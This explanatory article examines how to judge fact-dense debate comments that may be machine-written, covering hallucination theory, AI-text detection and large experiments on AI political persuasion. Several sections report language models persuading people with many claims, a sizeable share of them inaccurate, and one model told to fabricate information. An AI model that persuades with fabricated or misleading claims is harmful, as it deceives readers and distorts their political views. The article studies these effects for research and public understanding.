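# Detecting fact-dense arguments that may be machine-written in online debates

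## What a fact-dense rebuttal is and what there is to detect

A fact-dense rebuttal is a reply in an argument that rests its case on specifics: figures, dates, studies, the words of officials. People have long written such replies in online debates, and a good one used to take a while, because somebody had to look things up. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write one within seconds on almost any political question. Readers and moderators who meet one may want to know whether a person wrote it, and they may also want to know whether the facts in it hold up. The following comment is invented, along with everything in it, but it has the usual shape:

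> You are wrong about rent caps. Building permits fell 31% in the two years after the 2019 cap. A 2022 study of 4,100 buildings found that repairs had fallen by a fifth. The housing minister admitted this in March 2023. I managed 60 flats under the cap.

### Four claims and what would verify them

The opening sentence only states a verdict. The other four each make a claim: a statistic, a study, an official's statement and a personal experience.

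To check the permit figure, a reader needs official permit statistics for the years around 2019. The writer names no city or country, so the reader has to ask or guess which place the figure covers, and then work out which two years the writer meant.

The rebuttal doesn't give the study's author, title or journal. A reader can search for 2022 research on 4,100 buildings and check whether any result measured repairs and found a drop of about 20%. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the study doesn't exist, since it may be in a consultant's PDF that no search engine has indexed.

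A reader can check the claim about the minister against parliamentary transcripts and press reports from March 2023. But the word "this" is ambiguous, since it could mean the permits, the repairs or the whole case against rent caps. The minister may have conceded only a dip in permits.

As for the 60 flats, an employer's records would settle the matter, but a stranger in a comment thread doesn't have them.

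Professional fact-checkers have had to decide which of these sentences count as claims. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, first defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but found this too loose to apply consistently. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes the seven categories that replaced it, including quantities, correlation or causation, predictions, and a mixed class that covers quotations, among other things. Personal experience has its own category because public information can seldom confirm it; the paper's example is "I can't save for a deposit." The definition in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024), however, accepts personal testimony as evidence, so the 60 flats would probably qualify under it.

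A *fact-checkable claim*, in the stricter sense, is a statement specific enough to check against evidence. The sample comment has three, plus a fourth statement that looks just as specific but that a stranger couldn't check. The number of such claims in a message or conversation is its *claim density*. Three in five short sentences is high. When Full Fact's volunteers sorted 4,080 sentences from British political television, they marked 55% as containing no claim.

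The writer also implies a claim without stating it. "After the 2019 cap, building permits fell" invites the reader to conclude that the cap caused the fall. Under the guidelines in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, causation counts only where the writer states it outright, so a checker who followed them would verify the 31% but not the causal inference, even though the argument depends mostly on that inference.

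That is one reason why "true" and "false" don't cover all the possible results of a check. The permit figure is true if official statistics show a fall of 31%, and false if they show 13%, perhaps because somebody swapped two digits. It is a *fabricated detail* if it is a specific with no source in reality, whether a person invented it or a model produced it by error. A fabricated 31% could still be close to the real figure by luck, since fabrication depends on where the number came from, not on whether it matches the world. The figure could also be true but misleading, for example if permits fell just as far in neighbouring cities without a cap, or if builders had rushed to file in 2018 to beat the deadline. The claim about the 60 flats is uncheckable, but that alone doesn't make it doubtful.

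Fabricated studies are especially time-consuming to check. A checker can correct a wrong figure attributed to a real source with one lookup, but has no obvious point at which to stop searching for a study that doesn't exist.

### Who wrote it, is it true, does it persuade

These questions are separate, as the sample comment shows. A retired property manager could have written it using the permit statistics. A campaigner could have written the same words and made up the study. A language model with web search could have taken every number from an official page, and a model without search could have produced numbers that only sound right. Because the wording is identical in all four cases, a reader who looks nothing up and doesn't know who wrote the comment will find it equally convincing each time.

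So whether a machine wrote a comment is a separate question from whether the comment is true. Machine authorship is not even strong evidence of falsehood. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, most of whom argued about politics with language models. The researchers had a search-enabled model rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims above 50.

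### How a model produces a figure that has no source

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be only part of a word). It computes a probability for every possible next word given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

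In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to text from an enormous collection of real writing. In that collection, a percentage often follows a phrase like "building permits fell", so the model reliably learns that a percentage belongs there. If the right figure appeared many times, the model will give it most of the probability. But if it appeared once or never, the probability is spread over many plausible values, and the procedure that chooses the next word still selects one. The result might be 31%, written in the same confident prose as a figure from a statistics office.

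Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this intuition into a theorem ("hallucination" is the field's word for a confident, plausible falsehood from a model). They show that a model's error rate in producing valid statements is at least about twice its error rate in sorting statements into valid and invalid, provided that its probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. A model can sort spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but an isolated date follows none. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate after this first stage of training is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.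 Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

A year earlier, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the same researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. This second case closely resembles the sample comment's "2022 study". It is also somewhat puzzling for the theory, because scholars mention publications repeatedly on web pages and in reference lists, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

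Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does, but most of the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, guessing would score better than a blank only when *p* exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. Few popular tests have such a penalty. A vague answer also earns nothing, so a model scores better on average by guessing "September 30" than by saying "Sometime in autumn".

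Newer models make far fewer of these errors than early ones did, and web search helps. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of all the questions correctly. But commenters may use other models, and the risk of errors also depends on the subject. Models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in their training text, a pattern that *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established. Building permits in one city after one local law are probably among the rarest political topics in that text.

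### Between human and machine

Each of the four imagined authors above was either a person or a model, but a real comment can be the work of both. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) points out that many requests to language models ask for edits to the user's own text. The property manager, for example, might write her comment in Polish and have a model translate it, or write it in clumsy English and ask for better grammar. She might also give the model the permit table with a few notes, or type "argue against rent caps" and paste the result. In the translated version, the model chose every English word, but the facts and argument are all hers.

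Researchers have therefore started to measure AI involvement by degree. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses an edit ratio, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the human text into the edited one, divided by the length of the longer text. The paper assigns 0 to untouched human writing and 1 to fully generated text. It covers eight kinds of editing, including grammar, paraphrase and adding detail. Suppose the property manager wrote "A 2022 study found repairs down by a fifth", and a model asked to add detail inserted "of 4,100 buildings". If the edited comment is 43 words long, those three words give it an edit ratio of 0.07. By this measure the comment is almost entirely human, even though the model made up the sample size.

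A single number also omits how AI was used. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies the scope of AI editing (how much of the text the model edited) by its intensity (how heavily it changed those parts). Light edits to 80% of a comment at an intensity of 0.25 therefore score 0.2, the same as a complete rewrite of one fifth of it. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) instead separates the creator of a text from its editor and sorts texts into four classes.

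Shan and colleagues compared human, generated and edited text across eight models and five types of writing. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and spread its word use more evenly. Editing raised variety only slightly and made word use less even, so edited text is not just a weaker version of generated text. Their style measures could separate edited text from generated text, but were much worse at separating it from human text.

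Even a complete description of a text's wording would not show who did the thinking behind it. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Olivier Las Vergnas (2026), an emeritus professor at Université Paris Nanterre, imagines two researchers. One hands an argument over to a model and accepts the result more or less unread, while the other works out the same argument in a long critical exchange with the model. Both then ask it for a final formulation and receive identical text. Las Vergnas argues that no finer set of categories can tell the two cases apart from that text alone. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's maker puts into its word choices and can check with a secret key, has a similar limit. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, so a mark does not show that Claude was the original author.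 "AI-written" is therefore a matter of degree in several respects, and a yes-or-no answer requires choosing a cut-off.

### The numbers that matter

An *AI-text detector* is software that judges from the wording alone whether a person or a machine wrote a text. If it flags 2 of every 100 human-written comments, its *false positive rate* is 2%. If it misses 10 of every 100 machine-written ones, its *false negative rate* is 10%. A stricter threshold for flagging comments lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

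How much those errors matter depends on the *base rate*, the share of all texts in a setting that are machine-written. When that share is tiny, even a careful detector can flag more human-written texts than machine-written ones. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) measured the share in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. Among long comments, it peaked at 1.28% in r/politics, in September 2023, and reached 8.46% in r/teenagers. These figures are cautious because the study counted only texts that its detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. More recent estimates for other settings are much higher. Nearly 25% of webpages contained some AI-generated text by August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues,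 2026) cites an estimate of over 40% for long LinkedIn posts.

We can learn little about short comments from any of these figures. Wu and colleagues left out posts under 50 words because they give a detector too little text to analyze, and La Cava and colleagues required at least 250 tokens. The 43-word sample comment would have been too short for either study.

A separate measure, the *persuasive effect*, shows how much an argument changes minds. It is the difference in average agreement, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who saw the argument and a control group who did not. When Hackenburg and colleagues simply told models to be as persuasive as possible, a conversation had an effect of 8.34 points. Effects tended to be larger where claim density was higher. A single written message moved people less than a conversation. The comment on rent caps is closer to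 a single message, at least until someone replies to it.

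## The 77,000-person experiment on what makes AI persuasive

The figure of 8.34 points comes from an experiment that was, as far as its researchers knew, the largest on AI persuasion when *Science* published it in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues studied how a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on its size, its training, what it knows about the person, and the kind of argument it uses. They found that models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with checkable claims, but that more of those claims then tended to be wrong. Both findings are relevant to fact-dense rebuttals, although the experiment took place in a setting quite unlike a comment thread.

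### How the experiment worked

The researchers ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The studies had 42,357 different participants, but the total is given as 76,977 because it counts people again for each additional study they joined.

Each participant received one political issue at random, answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. They could stop after two turns and still collect their full fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the same three questions again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

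The 707 issue positions came partly from the polling company YouGov and partly from GPT-4o, which wrote left-leaning and right-leaning positions on subjects such as immigration and housing costs. The 19 models ranged from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the absolute numbers apply to the AI of early 2025, though the comparisons between kinds of argument may stay accurate for longer.

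The experiment randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, which strategy the model used and whether the model had information about the participant. This is the design's main strength, because if participants who met one strategy ended up agreeing more than those who met another, the strategy very probably caused the difference.

### Facts against stories and values

The experiment compared eight strategies, each a written instruction (a *prompt*) to the model. Under the basic prompt, the model only had to be as persuasive as possible. Under the information prompt, it had to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Most of the others came from research on how people persuade each other. In "moral reframing", for example, the model linked its position to the listener's values, and in "deep canvassing" it drew out the listener's views at length before arguing. Under the "norms"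 prompt, it had to show that other people, especially those similar to the listener, already agreed. A mixed prompt described all the techniques and let the model choose among them.

The information prompt had the largest effect, at 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The mixed prompt came second. Storytelling and norms did about as well as the basic prompt, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the last two might work better for a human speaker, for example if people think an AI has no real empathy.

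The researchers also used GPT-4o to extract every fact-checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all. The third study, which used only commercial models, gives the widest spread:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Debate techniques | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Mixed | 12.4 | +1.87 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.91 |
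| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.47 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.82 |

Across all three studies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight prompts. The 0.30 is an average, and the figure varied depending on which prompts were compared. In the third study, the information prompt produced 19.4 more claims and 6.28 more points than deep canvassing, or 0.32 points per claim. Compared with the basic prompt, it produced 17.5 more claims but only 2.81 more points, or 0.16 per claim.

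A further analysis covered every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation. The researchers first predicted how many claims a model would make in each of these conditions, then predicted people's final opinions in three ways. The baseline used only people's initial opinions and the study they were in. The second version added the predicted number of claims. The third also added a direct prediction of how far each condition would move people, which sets a rough upper limit on what the conditions can explain. By this measure, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions, and for 75% among models with full commercial training. The 44% describes differences between conditions, not why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

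Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. In the simplest version, the model was given the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In others, the researchers also used age, education, party and other details to train the model or to select its replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by less than one point in every version. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no statistically reliable advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader. The new experiment was big enough to detect a small advantage. A stranger in a comment thread who knows almost nothing about the other person therefore loses little persuasiveness by posting a generic reply.

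Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. But later training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat its August 2024 version by 3.50 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also built a *reward model*, a second model that chose which of at least 12 candidate replies to send by predicting which would persuade most. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from 5.93 to 8.97 points, about level with the August GPT-4o. Many small open models can run on a laptop, so people can generate persuasive replies without a leading company's model or permission.

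### Why the link is not proof of cause

The experiment randomised the prompt but not the number of claims in each reply. It therefore shows that telling a model to use facts made it more persuasive, but not that the facts themselves caused the effect. The information prompt may also have made the replies longer, better organised, more confident or more relevant, and any of these could have persuaded people.

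A direct test would change only the claims. In the sample comment, researchers could replace "31%" with "sharply" and "a 2022 study of 4,100 buildings" with an equally long but vague phrase, then show each version to randomly chosen readers. Even this test would be imperfect, because vague writing may also sound less competent.

Some of the data suggest that adding claims does not always make a model more persuasive. In the third study, models given the norms prompt made nearly three times as many claims as those given the basic prompt, but were slightly less persuasive. A claim that most people agree with a policy can be checked, but it may not give anyone much reason to support the policy. The content of claims presumably matters as well as their number.

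When the researchers applied the reward model to open models in the second study, it added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain, so selecting the most persuasive reply must have improved something else too.

The link between information and persuasion also appeared when the researchers replaced claim counts with participants' agreement that "I feel like I learned a lot." Across prompts, the correlation between this answer and persuasion was 0.90, so the link does not depend on how GPT-4o counts claims. But participants answered after the conversation, and changing their minds may have made them feel that they had learned something. Stronger support comes from earlier work on human persuaders, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, which also found that messages with richer information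 persuade people more.

Facts are probably one cause of the persuasion. The paper calls them "a key mechanism", which is plausible but somewhat stronger than the study's design supports. Adding one more statistic to a comment won't necessarily gain 0.30 points.

### More claims, less accuracy

The same conversations show what happened to the truth of the claims. The overall figure of 81% rated accurate, meaning above 50 out of 100, covers large differences between models and prompts. These are the results for the four commercial models in the third study:

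| Model | Claims per conversation, information prompt | Rated accurate, other prompts | Rated accurate, information prompt | Persuasive effect, information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 90% | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 78% | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% | 11.8 |

Every model became less accurate when it had to argue from facts. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, while the older version, which made far fewer claims, lost only about five percentage points. The newer version made roughly ten or eleven inaccurate claims per conversation, and the older one made fewer than two. But the newer version also made about 17 accurate claims, compared with about nine for the older one, so its greater persuasiveness could have come entirely from true statements.

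Grok-3 is an exception to the link between the number of claims and persuasion. It made 35 claims, the most of the four models, yet persuaded people less than GPT-4.5 did with 22. More than half of Grok-3's claims were wrong, and some participants may have noticed that something was off. Or 35 claims may be too many to take in during a short conversation. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

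The experiment also didn't test why accuracy fell, but one possible reason is that models are more likely to make errors about facts that appeared rarely in their training text. A model that makes three claims about housing can use the most common facts. By the twentieth claim, it has probably run out of those and moved on to rarer ones.

The researchers also tested how persuasive AI is when someone uses every available method at once. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion, based only on the experimental conditions, and then measured the actual effect. It was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The AI models made 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, against 5.6 on average, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, against 16.0% on average. The 16.0% average is lower than the 19%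 inaccuracy rate across all claims, probably because conversations with many claims count for more when claims are pooled than when conversations are averaged. The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly different values, including 29.7% inaccurate claims instead of 30.0% and 26.5 points instead of 26.1, but the other main results barely changed.

Persuasion and accuracy didn't always trade off, however. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and didn't significantly change persuasion. Among open models with the same later training, the bigger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. Accuracy fell mainly when a prompt or a training method pushed a model towards more persuasive replies.

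The experiment also doesn't measure how many claims were fabricated, because a rating of 50 or less, which counted as inaccurate, could equally go to an outdated figure or an exaggeration. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their ratings agreed well with those of the search-enabled GPT-4o that had checked the claims (a correlation of 0.84). But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the table, so the ratings for the less accurate models had less direct support.

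### Did falsehood help?

If the most persuasive conversations also contained the most errors, the errors might have helped persuade people. A writer who is free to invent statistics can make them fit the argument. For example, if a real housing study found that repairs fell by 4% in some districts and rose in others, the writer could claim that they fell by a fifth. Alternatively, the errors might be a by-product, because a model that makes more claims makes more mistakes, and people might be responding to the claims in general.

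In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than under the ordinary information prompt. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.157). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.3 points, so telling the model to fabricate almost certainly didn't make it much more persuasive.

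But the instruction hardly changed how many of the model's claims were inaccurate. Conversations under the information prompt averaged about nine claims in that study, so an increase of 2.51 percentage points means about one more inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, so few of them would barely change the average. The test is therefore good evidence that asking the model to lie didn't make it more persuasive, but only weak evidence about how persuasive false claims are.

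The researchers also compared all their conditions, controlling for the total number of claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three studies. This also favours the by-product explanation, though not conclusively, because total and inaccurate claims tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Some coverage went further, including Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, whose subheading said that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". The experiment can't establish that, because it didn't compare true and false versions of the same claims. It does show that AI can be very persuasive while making many errors. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, nearly a third of the claims were inaccurate, yet people's views moved by 15.9 points. The experiment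 doesn't show whether people noticed the false claims, a question that a later contest with champion debaters addressed.

### One message or a conversation

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation. This side comparison is the part of the experiment that most resembles a comment thread. The messages moved people by 6.1 and 6.9 points, respectively. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.94 and 3.60 points more, an increase of about 50%.

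By contrast, the earlier *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British result deserves more weight on the immediate effect because its sample was much larger and the advantage of interactive exchanges appeared with two different models.

The advantage didn't last, though. When the researchers contacted participants from the first study a month later, the effect of the conversation had shrunk from 8.80 points to 3.17, and that of the static message from 6.05 to 3.00. The remaining gap of 0.17 points is far too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who wants to influence what readers think a month later may therefore lose little by posting one good message instead of staying to argue. In a second set of conversations, which had no static message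 for comparison, 42% of the initial effect remained after a month.

Even the static message was very different from the sample comment. It was nearly five times as long, and its readers were paid to read it. In a real thread, people scroll past comments, and the next reply may dispute every figure. The researchers also left static messages out of their analysis of claim density, so the experiment shows a link between claims and persuasion only in conversations. The link may well hold for single comments too.

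Two people arguing back and forth in a thread are in a situation more like the experiment's conversations. Most of the audience only reads, so they are probably closer to the participants who saw a static message. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether many people would willingly keep up a long, demanding political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey.

Participants also knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, but people reading a comment usually get no such notice. Because every persuasive message came from a model, we can't tell from the experiment whether a human with the same facts would have been more or less persuasive.

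### The companion study of voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a study of elections by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* on 4 December 2025, the same day as the *Science* paper. Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both. Most of the *Nature* study was about candidates, rather than policies as in the British experiment.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and then talked with a model that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the model was told to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the model argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in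 Poland, where it argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a three-round conversation raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of that increase remained a month later. People who had initially opposed the candidate moved more than supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted by 3.9 points after talking with the pro-Harris model for about six minutes. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though this comparison is rough because points on a rating scale don't translate directly into votes.

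These effects are much smaller than the 8 to 10 points that Hackenburg's team found for policy issues. People had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by late 2024, so a few more facts probably couldn't add much. A further experiment in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation, because the effect there reached double digits. Rent caps are more like the drugs measure than a presidential candidate, because many readers will not have thought about them for long.

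Lin and colleagues classified the models' behavior into 27 rhetorical strategies, and supplying factual information was again among the strongest predictors of persuasion. The models used emotional appeals and direct calls to vote less often, and with less effect. Conversations about policy also persuaded people more than conversations about personality. The analysis of strategies is weaker causal evidence than the British comparison of prompts, because a model could choose its strategy in response to the person, and receptive people may have led it to supply more facts.

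The researchers also checked thousands of the models' statements. Most were accurate, but in all three countries the models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, although both had instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, which would happen if the training text held fewer accurate arguments for one side. Accuracy ratings also depend on which sources the checker trusts, which could explain part of the gap. If the models really were less accurate when arguing for the right, someone who asked one to make the case for a right-leaning candidate was more likely to get a false detail, and could have posted it without meaning to deceive anyone.

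## AI against champion debaters, and whether people noticed false claims

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders for comparison, so several of the same researchers then tested AI against humans directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired members of the public with either an AI model or a human persuader in a text chat and measured how far each moved people's opinions. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. All four were preregistered, meaning the team fixed its designs and main analyses in a public record before collecting data.

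The human persuaders in the first three experiments included 132 ordinary people recruited online, 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (some of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

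Each of these conversations was about one of ten British policy positions and typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but telling them might have made little difference, since AI labels have not so far reduced persuasion. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They all followed the instruction that had worked best in the 77,000-person experiment, to argue with plenty of facts and evidence.

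### AI's lead over each group

In the first two experiments, AI moved people by 13.9 points on average compared with the control group, and by 6.0 points more than the elite debaters did. In the third, it moved people by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5), even though the canvassers had received the issues a week ahead. It also beat both groups of laypeople. Among participants who had initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the various human groups.

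Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual person who was more persuasive than the AI. People within a group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a more talented debater would probably not have closed a six-point gap. A change of style probably would not have closed it either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and the AI still led by 6.0 points when compared with those conversations.

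A fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The researchers also gave 43 of the elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI still led by 4.1 points. That is less than the 6.0-point lead in the other experiment, so the coaching may have helped, but other differences between the two experiments could explain part of the change.

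### An AI slowed to human speed

The AI sent 294 words per message in under a second, while an elite debater took 95 seconds to send 54. The second experiment tested how much this disadvantage for the debaters mattered by including an AI held to roughly human speed and length.

The delay was easy to arrange, because the software could simply hold back each message for a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder. The models followed word limits only loosely, and some kept overshooting. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters' average:

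next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words halfway through. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. If it averages 42 words in the second half, its overall average will be 51.

The actual averages came close to the debaters':

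| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |

The slowed AI was therefore no better than the coached debaters. It would probably still have beaten the debaters before their coaching, by a little under two points, although that comparison again uses results from two different experiments.

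The slowed AI also made fewer fact-checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is the main reason it was less persuasive. If the missing 25 claims accounted for the entire loss of 4.2 points, each would have been worth 0.17 points. Comparing the information prompt with the basic prompt in 2025 gave almost the same value.

But the restriction changed the length of the messages, the speed of the replies and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of these mattered. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. Speed might matter too, because a long, instant reply leaves little time to think of objections. A cleaner test would have kept the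 294 words and the instant replies but removed two thirds of the claims.

The researchers have some further evidence for their explanation. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. When the team used both word count and claim count to predict persuasion, claim count had the stronger association. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

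The number of claims could also account for most of the gap between people and machines. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted opinions from the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 6 claims to 12 counted as much as going from 12 to 24. After this adjustment, human persuaders did only 0.9 points worse than AI (95% interval from 3.0 points worse to 1.1 points better). That result excluded the slowed AI. With it included, people did 1.4 points better, which could also be chance. These results make the claim-based explanation fairly convincing, but, as in 2025, the evidence is correlational.

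It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that appeals to a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

The slowed AI is in some ways the more relevant opponent for comment threads. The 43-word sample comment is slightly shorter than one of that AI's messages and has three fact-checkable claims, compared with about two per message (12 over a typical six-turn conversation). A single comment of this length probably gives a machine little advantage over a well-prepared expert, but most people in a thread aren't well-prepared experts, and many sites allow much longer comments. Speed also matters less when the other side can reply the next morning. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and their human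 persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Someone in a real thread can paste in a paragraph prepared earlier, which would reduce the AI's advantage.

### What participants noticed

A model that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes has many chances to get something wrong. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between this rating and the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-checker judged inaccurate.

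A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. With a correlation of 0.05, someone could pick two conversations at random and guess that the one with the higher rating for lying also had the higher share of inaccurate claims. If both measures follow bell curves, the guess would be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Participants' suspicions were therefore almost no guide to how much of what they had read was inaccurate.

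Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion, and equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. If people had been discounting the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. But some of the difference may come from the fact-checker's errors, which change the count of accurate claims but not the total. This gives the total an advantage as a predictor even if people do discount falsehoods to some extent.

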